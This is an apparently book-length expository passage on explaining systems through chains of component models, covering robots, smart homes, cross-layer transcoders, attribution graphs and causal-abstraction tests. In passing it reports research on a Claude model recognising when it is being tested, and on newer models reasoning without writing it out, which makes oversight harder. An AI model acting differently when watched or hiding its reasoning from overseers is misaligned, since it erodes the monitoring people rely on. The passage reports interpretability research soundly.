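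Feedback causes a different problem. In the pressure regulator, the valve and the diaphragm affect each other, so engineers have to solve their equations together. An error stays limited if it shrinks each time it goes round the loop. If each round multiplies the existing error by *L* = 0.9 and adds a new error of 0.01, the total error can't exceed 0.1. If *L* is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

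Other loops run over time, as when the coffee robot's movement changes what its camera sees next. Engineers can treat such a loop as a longer chain in which each component appears once for every step. Merry and colleagues need this rearrangement because their criterion applies only to models without loops. Ten components and 100 steps become a chain of 1,000 stages, and an early error can put the simulated robot in a different room from the real one.

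Components can also interfere with one another through something they share, which software engineers call a *feature interaction*. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives an example from the blogging software WordPress. One plugin replaces a code in the text with a weather forecast. Another turns a colon followed by a closing bracket into a smiley. The weather code ends in those characters, so if the smiley plugin runs first, it alters the code and the forecast never appears. Both plugins work as described. Devices in a home can similarly compete for electricity or for their owner's attention.

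Some components have no designed connection and affect each other only through the physical world. Kästner and colleagues quote the software researcher Michael Jackson, who said that "the physical world has no compositionality." They describe a home with a heater, a ceiling fan and a controller that opens windows, where the fan can move warm air from the heater to an open window. Predicting the temperature would take a model of the air in that house, even if the models of all three controllers were perfect.

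That is too pessimistic for most everyday purposes. Kästner and colleagues themselves point out that imperfect divisions usually work and most plugins are compatible. But checking for the exceptions is laborious, because even ten components form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and any of these groups could have an interaction that its smaller subgroups lack.

The last problem comes from joining the models. Engineers fit and test each component model on inputs that its component receives in the real system. In the chain, the model instead receives another model's output, which may be slightly or completely wrong. Suppose the model of the person detector sometimes reports a person inside a wall. The real detector never does this, so the 98% that engineers measured for the navigation model doesn't apply to such an input, and nobody knows whether the model would respond as the real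 navigation module does.

A chain can also leave out a connection that matters. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that leaving variables out of an explanation amounts to a strong claim that they have no effect. They compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations of ten simulated systems. The only ones that reliably rejected wrong explanations included changing the omitted variables to see whether anything happened.

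### Using recorded signals

The simplest remedy for accumulating errors is to use the signals that the system recorded between components. To explain something the robot did yesterday, engineers can give each component model the input that its component received, so an error in one model can't affect the next. Engineers can also compare each model's output with the recorded one to see which step the chain fails to explain.

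This doesn't make the models more accurate. With ten models that are each right 98% of the time, up to 20% of actions will have at least one unexplained step. But the other nine steps may be explained correctly, and the engineer knows which one to investigate.

No recorded signals exist for events that haven't happened, so the chain has to run on its own outputs to predict what the robot will do tomorrow, or what it would have done with the charger unplugged. Engineers should therefore test the chain on its own outputs as well as on recorded inputs. If every model does well on recorded inputs but the chain does badly on its own outputs, the cause is accumulated error, an unfamiliar input or a missing interaction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping such predictions short, so that errors have fewer steps to grow.

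Nushi and colleagues used the boundaries differently, paying people online to correct the output of one component at a time. They fed each correction back into the captioning system and ran the remaining components as usual. Correcting the ranker's choices raised the share of satisfactory captions to 73.6%, though the designers had expected the detector to matter most. Correcting all three components raised it to 86.9%. The full set of corrections and ratings for 1,000 photographs cost $1,850. The method works only on signals that a person can read and correct, such as a list of words, which rules out most signals inside a neural network.

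### Modelling the interactions

When components interact through the physical world, engineers can add the missing connection to the chain. Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021) did this for smart homes in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*. In one of their examples, each app works correctly by itself. But when the owner leaves, a robot vacuum cleaner starts and triggers a motion sensor, and an app meant to welcome the owner home unlocks the patio door.

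Their program, IoTSeer, builds a small automaton for each device, with an equation for its effect on temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion or smoke. It then connects each device to the sensors it can affect, taking distance into account, and combines the effects of several devices. The way to combine them depends on the quantity, because temperature increases add up but decibels don't. Two devices that each produce 60 decibels at a sensor together produce 63, so an alarm set to 62 would go off only when both are running. IoTSeer also includes the effects of one quantity on another, such as the effect of temperature on humidity readings.

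Ozmen and colleagues tested IoTSeer in a real house with 14 devices, six sensors and 39 apps. It found 16 violations of safety rules, all of which they reproduced in the house. Earlier methods found only two of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms. Fitting the equations took about 30 minutes of measurements per device. This is good evidence that explicit interaction models can work in one house with six kinds of physical effect. But IoTSeer searches for violations and doesn't prove there are no others. It would also miss any effect that isn't among the six.

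Designers can instead prevent interactions, or settle them with a fixed rule. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in which cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each suggest a different speed, and the car takes the lowest. This rule makes the car safer and easier to explain, since the rule itself is a complete composition annotation. Kästner and colleagues also recommend listing the resources that each component uses, inspecting pairs of components for conflicts, and testing the assembled system as well as its parts.

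### Stating ranges and error bounds

Each component model should come with the range of inputs on which engineers have tested it. If they tested the detector's model in daylight at distances of one to six metres, the chain can give a warning when the robot looks down a dark hallway. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because the engineers may have tested dim light and long distances but never both together.

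*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a more flexible check, which is to train several models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Disagreement suggests that an input is unlike the training data, but agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

A chain can also pass on a margin of error with each signal. Suppose the docking component charges the robot when it is within 5 cm of the charger, and the position model has a margin of 1 cm. If the model gives 3 cm, the real distance is between 2 and 4 cm, so the explanation that the robot was close enough to charge must be correct. If it gives 4.9 cm, the real distance is between 3.9 and 5.9 cm, so the chain should report that the robot may or may not charge. Margins don't make the chain more accurate, but they show which actions it can't yet explain. If they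 grow too quickly along the chain, it will be unable to explain most actions.

Researchers have tried to give explanations of neural networks a similar guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the *compact proofs* method, in which a program takes a network and an explanation of it and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. A more faithful explanation allows a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof of it. An explanation that is wrong about the mechanism will usually give a poor guarantee, even if it predicts the network's outputs well.

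*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the method on transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, trained on a toy task. Even in these small models, accumulating error was a key obstacle. An explanation leaves many small errors with no recognisable pattern, and a proof must allow for the worst case of each one. The paper suggests that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. Such estimates might be possible for larger networks, but they would be less informative about the unusual actions that people most often want explained.

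## Replacing a neural network with a chain of simpler parts

Researchers at Anthropic have made the most developed attempt to chain component models inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's MLP layers with a new type of transcoder, leaves the attention layers in place, and traces how the transcoder's features lead from a prompt to the next token. The researchers applied this method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Several groups have since re-implemented the method. According to Neuronpedia, one open-source version supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

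Each explanation covers a single output token on a single prompt, so an answer of 100 tokens would need 100 of them.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. The features of a *cross-layer transcoder* read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k* for one token, and *y*ₖ is the real MLP output there, the encoder and decoder are:

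*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₖ = *D*(1→*k*) *a*₁ + *D*(2→*k*) *a*₂ + … + *D*(*k*→*k*) *a*ₖ

The product *E*ₖ *x*ₖ is a list of weighted sums, one for each feature. JumpReLU keeps a sum if it exceeds that feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, which gives the activations *a*ₖ. *D*(1→*k*) contains the vectors that layer 1's features add to the output of layer *k*. The estimate for layer 3, *ŷ*₃, is therefore the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3.

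Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ*ₖ and *y*ₖ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. For a feature with activation *a* and decoder vectors of total length *d*, the penalty is *λ* tanh(*c* × *d* × *a*), where *λ* and *c* are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly active one. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

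The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%.

Writing to later layers makes the explanations shorter. When a network strengthens the same concept over several layers, ordinary transcoders need a new feature at each layer. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. However, it needs a much larger decoder, with 666 sets of decoder vectors instead of 36 for a 36-layer network. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features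 for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

The shorter path can also be wrong. In the ordinary transcoders' version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer version leaves this out, even if the original network works this way. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues tested this problem in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026), using a toy model whose steps they knew. The transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. They also found preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

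### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Researchers build it as follows:

1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record every MLP output, the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), and the numbers by which the network rescales the residual stream before each layer.
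2. Put the cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP layers, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the recorded MLP output. Add the difference back as an *error node*.
4. For each active feature, calculate how much every earlier feature, error node and prompt token contributed to it. Do the same for the output token.
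5. Remove the nodes and connections that had little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features, and group those that play the same role.

Step 4 is easy because step 2 fixes the attention patterns and rescaling, which leaves only addition and multiplication by constants between one feature and the next. A feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed weight, and the later feature is active if the sum of all contributions exceeds its threshold. For example, if a feature labelled "say Austin" receives 2.4 from "Texas", 1.1 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from error nodes, the total is 4.0. With a threshold of 3, the feature is active.

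Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the contributions and express each as a share of everything its target receives. In the example, "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" in turn supplies half the input to the output token, "Texas" has an influence of 30% along this path. To add up all paths of every length, they put the shares in a matrix *A* and calculate:

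*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

*A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ covers paths of three steps, and so on. *I* is the identity matrix. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections.

### Why the graph matches the network exactly

The altered network gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt researchers used to build the graph. If the real MLP produced 5.0 at some position and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error node adds the missing 0.8. Every layer then receives the same input as in the original network, so errors can't build up.

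Any transcoder would give an exact match once the error nodes are included. If it always output zeros, the error nodes would carry the entire output of the MLP layers. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace it further back, because it has no inputs in the graph.

An error node also applies only to its own prompt. If someone changes one word, the researchers have to run the original network again to calculate new error nodes. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a *local replacement model*, which includes the error corrections, from a *full replacement model*, in which the transcoder's output replaces every MLP layer without correction. Only the full model is a chain of component models that can run without the original network.

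### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The network could have found Dallas's state and then that state's capital, or it could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

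The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin", which raised the probability of the right token. To check the "Texas" step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original network and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento".

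A graph can also show how features combine to produce an answer, which labels for individual neurons leave out. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the path for last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which favours answers ending in 5. Another path works with approximate sizes and favours answers around 92, so together they favour 95.

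The network needs an intermediate step such as the "6 + 9" feature because no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds one contribution from each number and is active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so together they add up to the same amount as the first two totals. Since the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature is also active for a pair that makes 4 or 6.

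Such clear results are the exception. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

One reason is that the graphs take a lot of work to read. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. Many features were also narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A label such as "say 'during'" covers several features, each active in only some of the contexts where the word comes next.

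### Without the error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues let the attention layers run normally in the full replacement model and removed the corrections. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts.

The test used only prompts on which the original network gave the right token with less than 80% confidence. This left out easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test also left out every prompt the original network got wrong.

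Errors accumulate from one substitute to the next, as in any chain where each part runs on the output of the part before it. If the substitutes for the 17 MLP layers each failed independently 4% of the time, that would be enough to produce this result.

### Completeness and replacement scores

A local replacement model always matches the network, so researchers measure how much of its graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

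In a chain of three steps where error nodes supply 10% of the input at every step, the completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73, because each step adds more influence that nobody can trace to the prompt. With five steps, the replacement score falls to 0.59, so shorter paths help. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, a cross-layer transcoder and ordinary transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

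*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compares several ways of choosing which features are active, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Each method had 32,768 features per layer. One used JumpReLU with a penalty, and another always used the 10 strongest features in each layer. The paper's own method used the 360 strongest features in the whole network, regardless of layer. The scores are averages over 100 prompts.

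| Choice of active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The variance unexplained is the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce, averaged over the layers. With 10 features in each layer, the unexplained share in individual layers was between about 5% and 12% in the first few and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Sharing the 360 features across layers moved some of them to these difficult layers, but it lowered the unexplained share there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it slightly in the last nine layers.

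Making the transcoders larger would improve them slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that rate continued, halving the unexplained variance from its current 27% would take about 76 times as many features, or roughly 90 million instead of 1.2 million. This is a long extrapolation, because they tested only up to 1.2 million.

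Smaller networks give better scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20–30% of the variance unexplained. Its prompts and settings differ from those of Zhuo and colleagues, so network size may not account for the whole difference. Draye, Palit and colleagues also tried training transcoders directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

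These scores still describe graphs that are too large to read. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to different sizes and counted everything they removed as error:

| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 27 nodes in an afternoon, but 42% of their input, weighted by influence, would be unexplained.

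The averages can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see which features were involved in the refusal but couldn't trace what in the request had activated them. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. Zhuo and colleagues' 100 prompts would not reveal this problem, because they came from the same kind of data as the training text and the network answered all of them correctly.

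### Replacing the layers of a vision network

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tests the same substitution in image classifiers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each one like a token. An extra *class token* collects information from the patches, and the classification depends on its final value. The table gives the accuracy of one 12-layer network on two sets of images after the researchers replaced some of its MLP layers.

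| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 5, for all tokens | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 9, for all tokens | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12, for all tokens | 51.1% | 68.9% |
| All 12, for the class token only | 61.7% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the transcoder left about 9% of the variance unexplained on average, yet replacing every layer in sequence reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Ordinary transcoders lost slightly less accuracy, scoring 53.9% on CIFAR-100 and 70.1% on ImageNet-100.

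The apparent success in the last row comes from a much easier test, because the original layers still process every patch. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest the result may also arise because the class token's final value draws on many layers and so depends less on any one of them.

Accuracy is also a weak measure of fidelity. The network with five replaced layers scored higher than the original on CIFAR-100, so it must have classified some images differently.

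### Accurate layers and accurate predictions

Researchers usually train transcoders to reconstruct each layer's output. They assume that a chain of accurate substitutes will predict what the network does, but later layers may ignore much of what a layer outputs, so a small error can matter more than a large one. Suppose a layer outputs the numbers 1 and 10, and later layers use only the first. A substitute that outputs 0 and 10 has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number that later layers use, while one that outputs 1 and 0 has a squared error of 100 and leaves the network's answer unchanged.

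In October 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski found a gap of this kind in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, about 50 in a layer, and set the rest to zero. By itself, this gave a worse reconstruction than using the layer's average output, and it changed the network's predictions a great deal. They then trained a linear correction, which multiplies the pruned layer's output by a matrix. With it, the network's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, but the reconstruction was still much worse. Further corrections improved the reconstruction without improving the predictions, and the main pattern held in other models.

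Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the network's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the correction was trained to match the original network's predictions as well as its layer outputs. Transcoders trained to match both might also do better.

The replacement score gives a third ranking. Graphs built from pruned neurons scored lower than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders when 10 to 100 units were active, but no lower than those from another type of transcoder. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction and the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. Someone choosing component models should therefore measure the property they need.

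### What frozen attention leaves out

For each token, an attention layer determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to copy from them. The graph covers the copying but doesn't explain the choice of tokens, which it takes from the recorded run.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The network continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". This is correct but doesn't explain why the network copied that word rather than one of the many others in the text. Researchers had already learned from very small networks that some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Older methods could show this mechanism, so in this case the attribution graph explains less than they do.

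The gap is more serious when nobody already knows the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, when given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the network identified 1945 as the correct year. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option and that influence the answer. They describe the rest of their explanation as largely conjecture.

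Explaining why attention draws information from particular tokens is hard because the choice depends on pairs of features, one on the token that receives the information and one on the token that supplies it. With 88 active features on each, there are 7,744 pairs to consider for just two tokens. The relevant computation may also be spread over several attention heads. CLT-Forge still freezes the attention patterns, and Draye and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

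The published scores don't measure how much this matters. An error node contains only what the transcoder misses in the MLP layers, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still contain nothing that explains why the network drew on one token instead of another. Zhuo and colleagues also chose prompts whose next token hadn't appeared earlier in the text, which excludes cases like Aunt Sally.

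Standard graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, an investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues could find these inactive features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", but this requires someone to suspect the cause beforehand.

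### What the laboratories concluded

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that changed their aims include people who helped develop these methods. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote an early paper on tracing circuits with transcoders. In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with a case from Anthropic, where researchers had studied whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises tests and adding a vector to its internal activations had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda wants researchers to judge their methods by measurable tasks connected to a safety goal instead of by how completely they explain a network.

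Lindsey, who also led the Dallas study, described Anthropic's new priorities on December 3, 2026. Much of the team's work is now meant to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Investigating misbehaviour also often requires knowing what drove a model's decision at a particular moment. The team therefore still needs to explain single actions, but a complete account of the network is no longer its main way of doing so.

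Others think researchers should keep pursuing a complete account. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) includes "complete mechanistic understanding" among six current research orientations, alongside the pragmatic one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by performance on practical tasks selects for methods that beat simpler alternatives, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. In a reply to Google DeepMind's post, a commenter argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, and gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

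These arguments are reasons to attempt a complete account, but they don't show that one is possible. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable is more relevant to whether it is possible. If that claim is right, researchers could build the graph from the network's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that with all the neurons included, the replacement score is 1, because no error remains for error nodes to represent. But a graph for one token could then contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and researchers would still have to explain the attention patterns.

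## Testing whether a chained explanation is true

An engineer who has built a chain for the coffee robot, or traced a path through a language model, still has to check whether the explanation is right. The tests range from comparing outputs to proving a limit on the error. Stronger tests take much more work, and researchers have so far completed the strongest only for very small networks or single layers.

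### Held-out inputs

The simplest test is to run the system and the chain on inputs that were not used to build the explanation, and count how often their outputs match. Engineers should set aside whole runs for testing, because consecutive camera images from the same run are nearly identical, so a model fitted to one image will probably match the system's output on the next.

If the chain matches the robot on 980 of 1,000 independent runs, its true fidelity on runs of that kind is probably between 97% and 99%. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because if the robot brings the coffee on 95% of requests, a model that always predicts coffee has a fidelity of 95%.

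Passing shows that the chain predicts ordinary behaviour, but not that the robot works the way the chain does.

### Rare and shifted inputs

Engineers can also choose difficult inputs, such as dark rooms, people half hidden behind doors, and requests on which the robot failed. They should report the fidelity for each group. These figures will be rough, because difficult cases are scarce. If the chain matches on 18 of 20 cases, its true fidelity could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

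Such inputs can expose an explanation that depends on a coincidence, like the human-shape rule for a detector that really responds to movement.

For neural networks, researchers can also check whether different examples lead to the same explanation. They often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

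An explanation that passes holds in the unusual situations somebody thought of. The test still compares only outputs, so the mechanism could be wrong.

### Changing the detector's message

An intervention test changes a value inside the system. Suppose that, according to the chain for the coffee robot, the planner asks for help once the detector has reported a person for two seconds, and otherwise the robot keeps searching the kitchen. Engineers overwrite the detector's message on its way to the planner and compare the robot's action with the chain's prediction.

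| Who is in the kitchen | Message the planner receives | Chain's prediction | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | "No person" | Keeps searching | Keeps searching |
| One person | "Person" for one second | Keeps searching | Keeps searching |
| Nobody | "Person" for three seconds | Asks for help | Keeps searching |

In the top row, the robot ignored someone standing in front of it, so the planner relies on the message. The bottom row shows that the chain is missing something. Suppose the engineers find that the planner also checks whether the laser scanner detects an obstacle where the person should be. The detector and the scanner agree in ordinary runs, so comparing outputs would not have revealed this connection. The engineers can add the scanner to the chain and repeat the test with both signals changed.

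A forced value can also put the system into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the detector never reports a person where the scanner finds empty space, the original chain would still predict every real action correctly, but it would be wrong about why the robot acts.

Whether a test can expose a false explanation also depends on the intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two internal values, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching B off doesn't change the output, which seems to support the explanation that only A matters. Switching A off likewise seems to support the explanation that only B matters. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 for the same input refutes the explanation that only A matters.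 In a large network, researchers usually don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* defines a simple model as true of a system if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. An *alignment* specifies which interventions match. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) define an alignment as a pairing of each variable in the simple model with a set of values in the network, plus a rule for translating between them.

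Suppose the simple model for adding two-digit numbers is the method taught in school: add the ones, carry a 1 if necessary, and add the tens. Researchers can test it on a language model as follows:

1. Run both on 27 + 64, where there is a 1 to carry.
2. Run both on 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry.
3. Return to 27 + 64, but replace the carry with its value from 18 + 11.
4. The school method now gives 81 instead of 91. Check whether the language model does too.
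5. Repeat this with many pairs of sums. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

For the coffee robot, the documentation gives the alignment, because the detector's message is a known signal. In a language model, nobody knows where the carry is represented, or whether it is represented at all. Geiger and colleagues therefore train a mapping from the network's activations to the simple model's variables so that the interventions match as often as possible. They restricted the mapping to rotations of the activations.

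*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that matching effects don't show where the network represents each variable. A definition that requires only matching effects would therefore leave the location unspecified, and anyone who wants to trace a fault to a component needs it.

### Mappings that are too flexible

A mapping trained to pass the test can itself do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for any desired output, each layer has some set of values that produces it. The mapping can then read the input from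 the layer, work out what the algorithm would do, and write in values that lead to that answer.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, and finding it might take an impractical amount of data. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With these mappings, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though they can't do the task. A small random network reached over 80% on a logic task. With rotations, accuracy on the sentences was close to 100% only when the language model was fully trained.

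Restricting the mapping therefore helps, but even simple mappings can produce false findings. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connect its output to nothing. A mapping can treat this neuron and the direction that controls the verb as one variable. Swapping that variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", although gender has no effect on the verb.

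They found such a variable in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a simple linear step on two dimensions. Nobody would seriously propose that explanation, but the same type of mapping also found a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had thought the carry was a plausible part of how the model adds but had failed to find it with rotations alone.

*Parasite Features* removed the two dimensions to check whether the model uses this carry. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently adds without the carry found in those dimensions. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

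A high score on interventions is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that an explanation is true. Researchers should also remove the supposed variable and check whether ordinary inputs already have values that lead to their own outputs. In Pythia-1b, they did for the real connection between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, but not for the false connection with gender.

### Many explanations for one network

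Even with a fixed standard, several incompatible explanations can pass. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Explanations of the tiny XOR network mentioned earlier are far from identifiable. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to align them perfectly with the network.

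They repeated the search on networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons each. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one.

These counts include the same algorithm located in different neurons, so they overstate the disagreement for someone who only wants to know the algorithm. An engineer who wants to repair the network also needs to know which neurons carry it out.

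Networks that have to do more may have fewer valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. Size alone didn't eliminate competing explanations, since they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

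### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests on pure noise produce about five false findings.

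*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in them is false. Each experiment used *probes*, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations, to compare a trained network with 100 randomised versions of it.

One experiment used 1,000 sentences to test whether probes on the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers did better than the randomised versions. You can often tell a word's part of speech from the word alone, and random layers preserve that information.

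A third experiment found that training had added some information about location to Pythia-160m. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the model's representations of their names. The experiment compared the trained model with a version whose layers were randomised but whose initial representations of the words were left intact. Those initial representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

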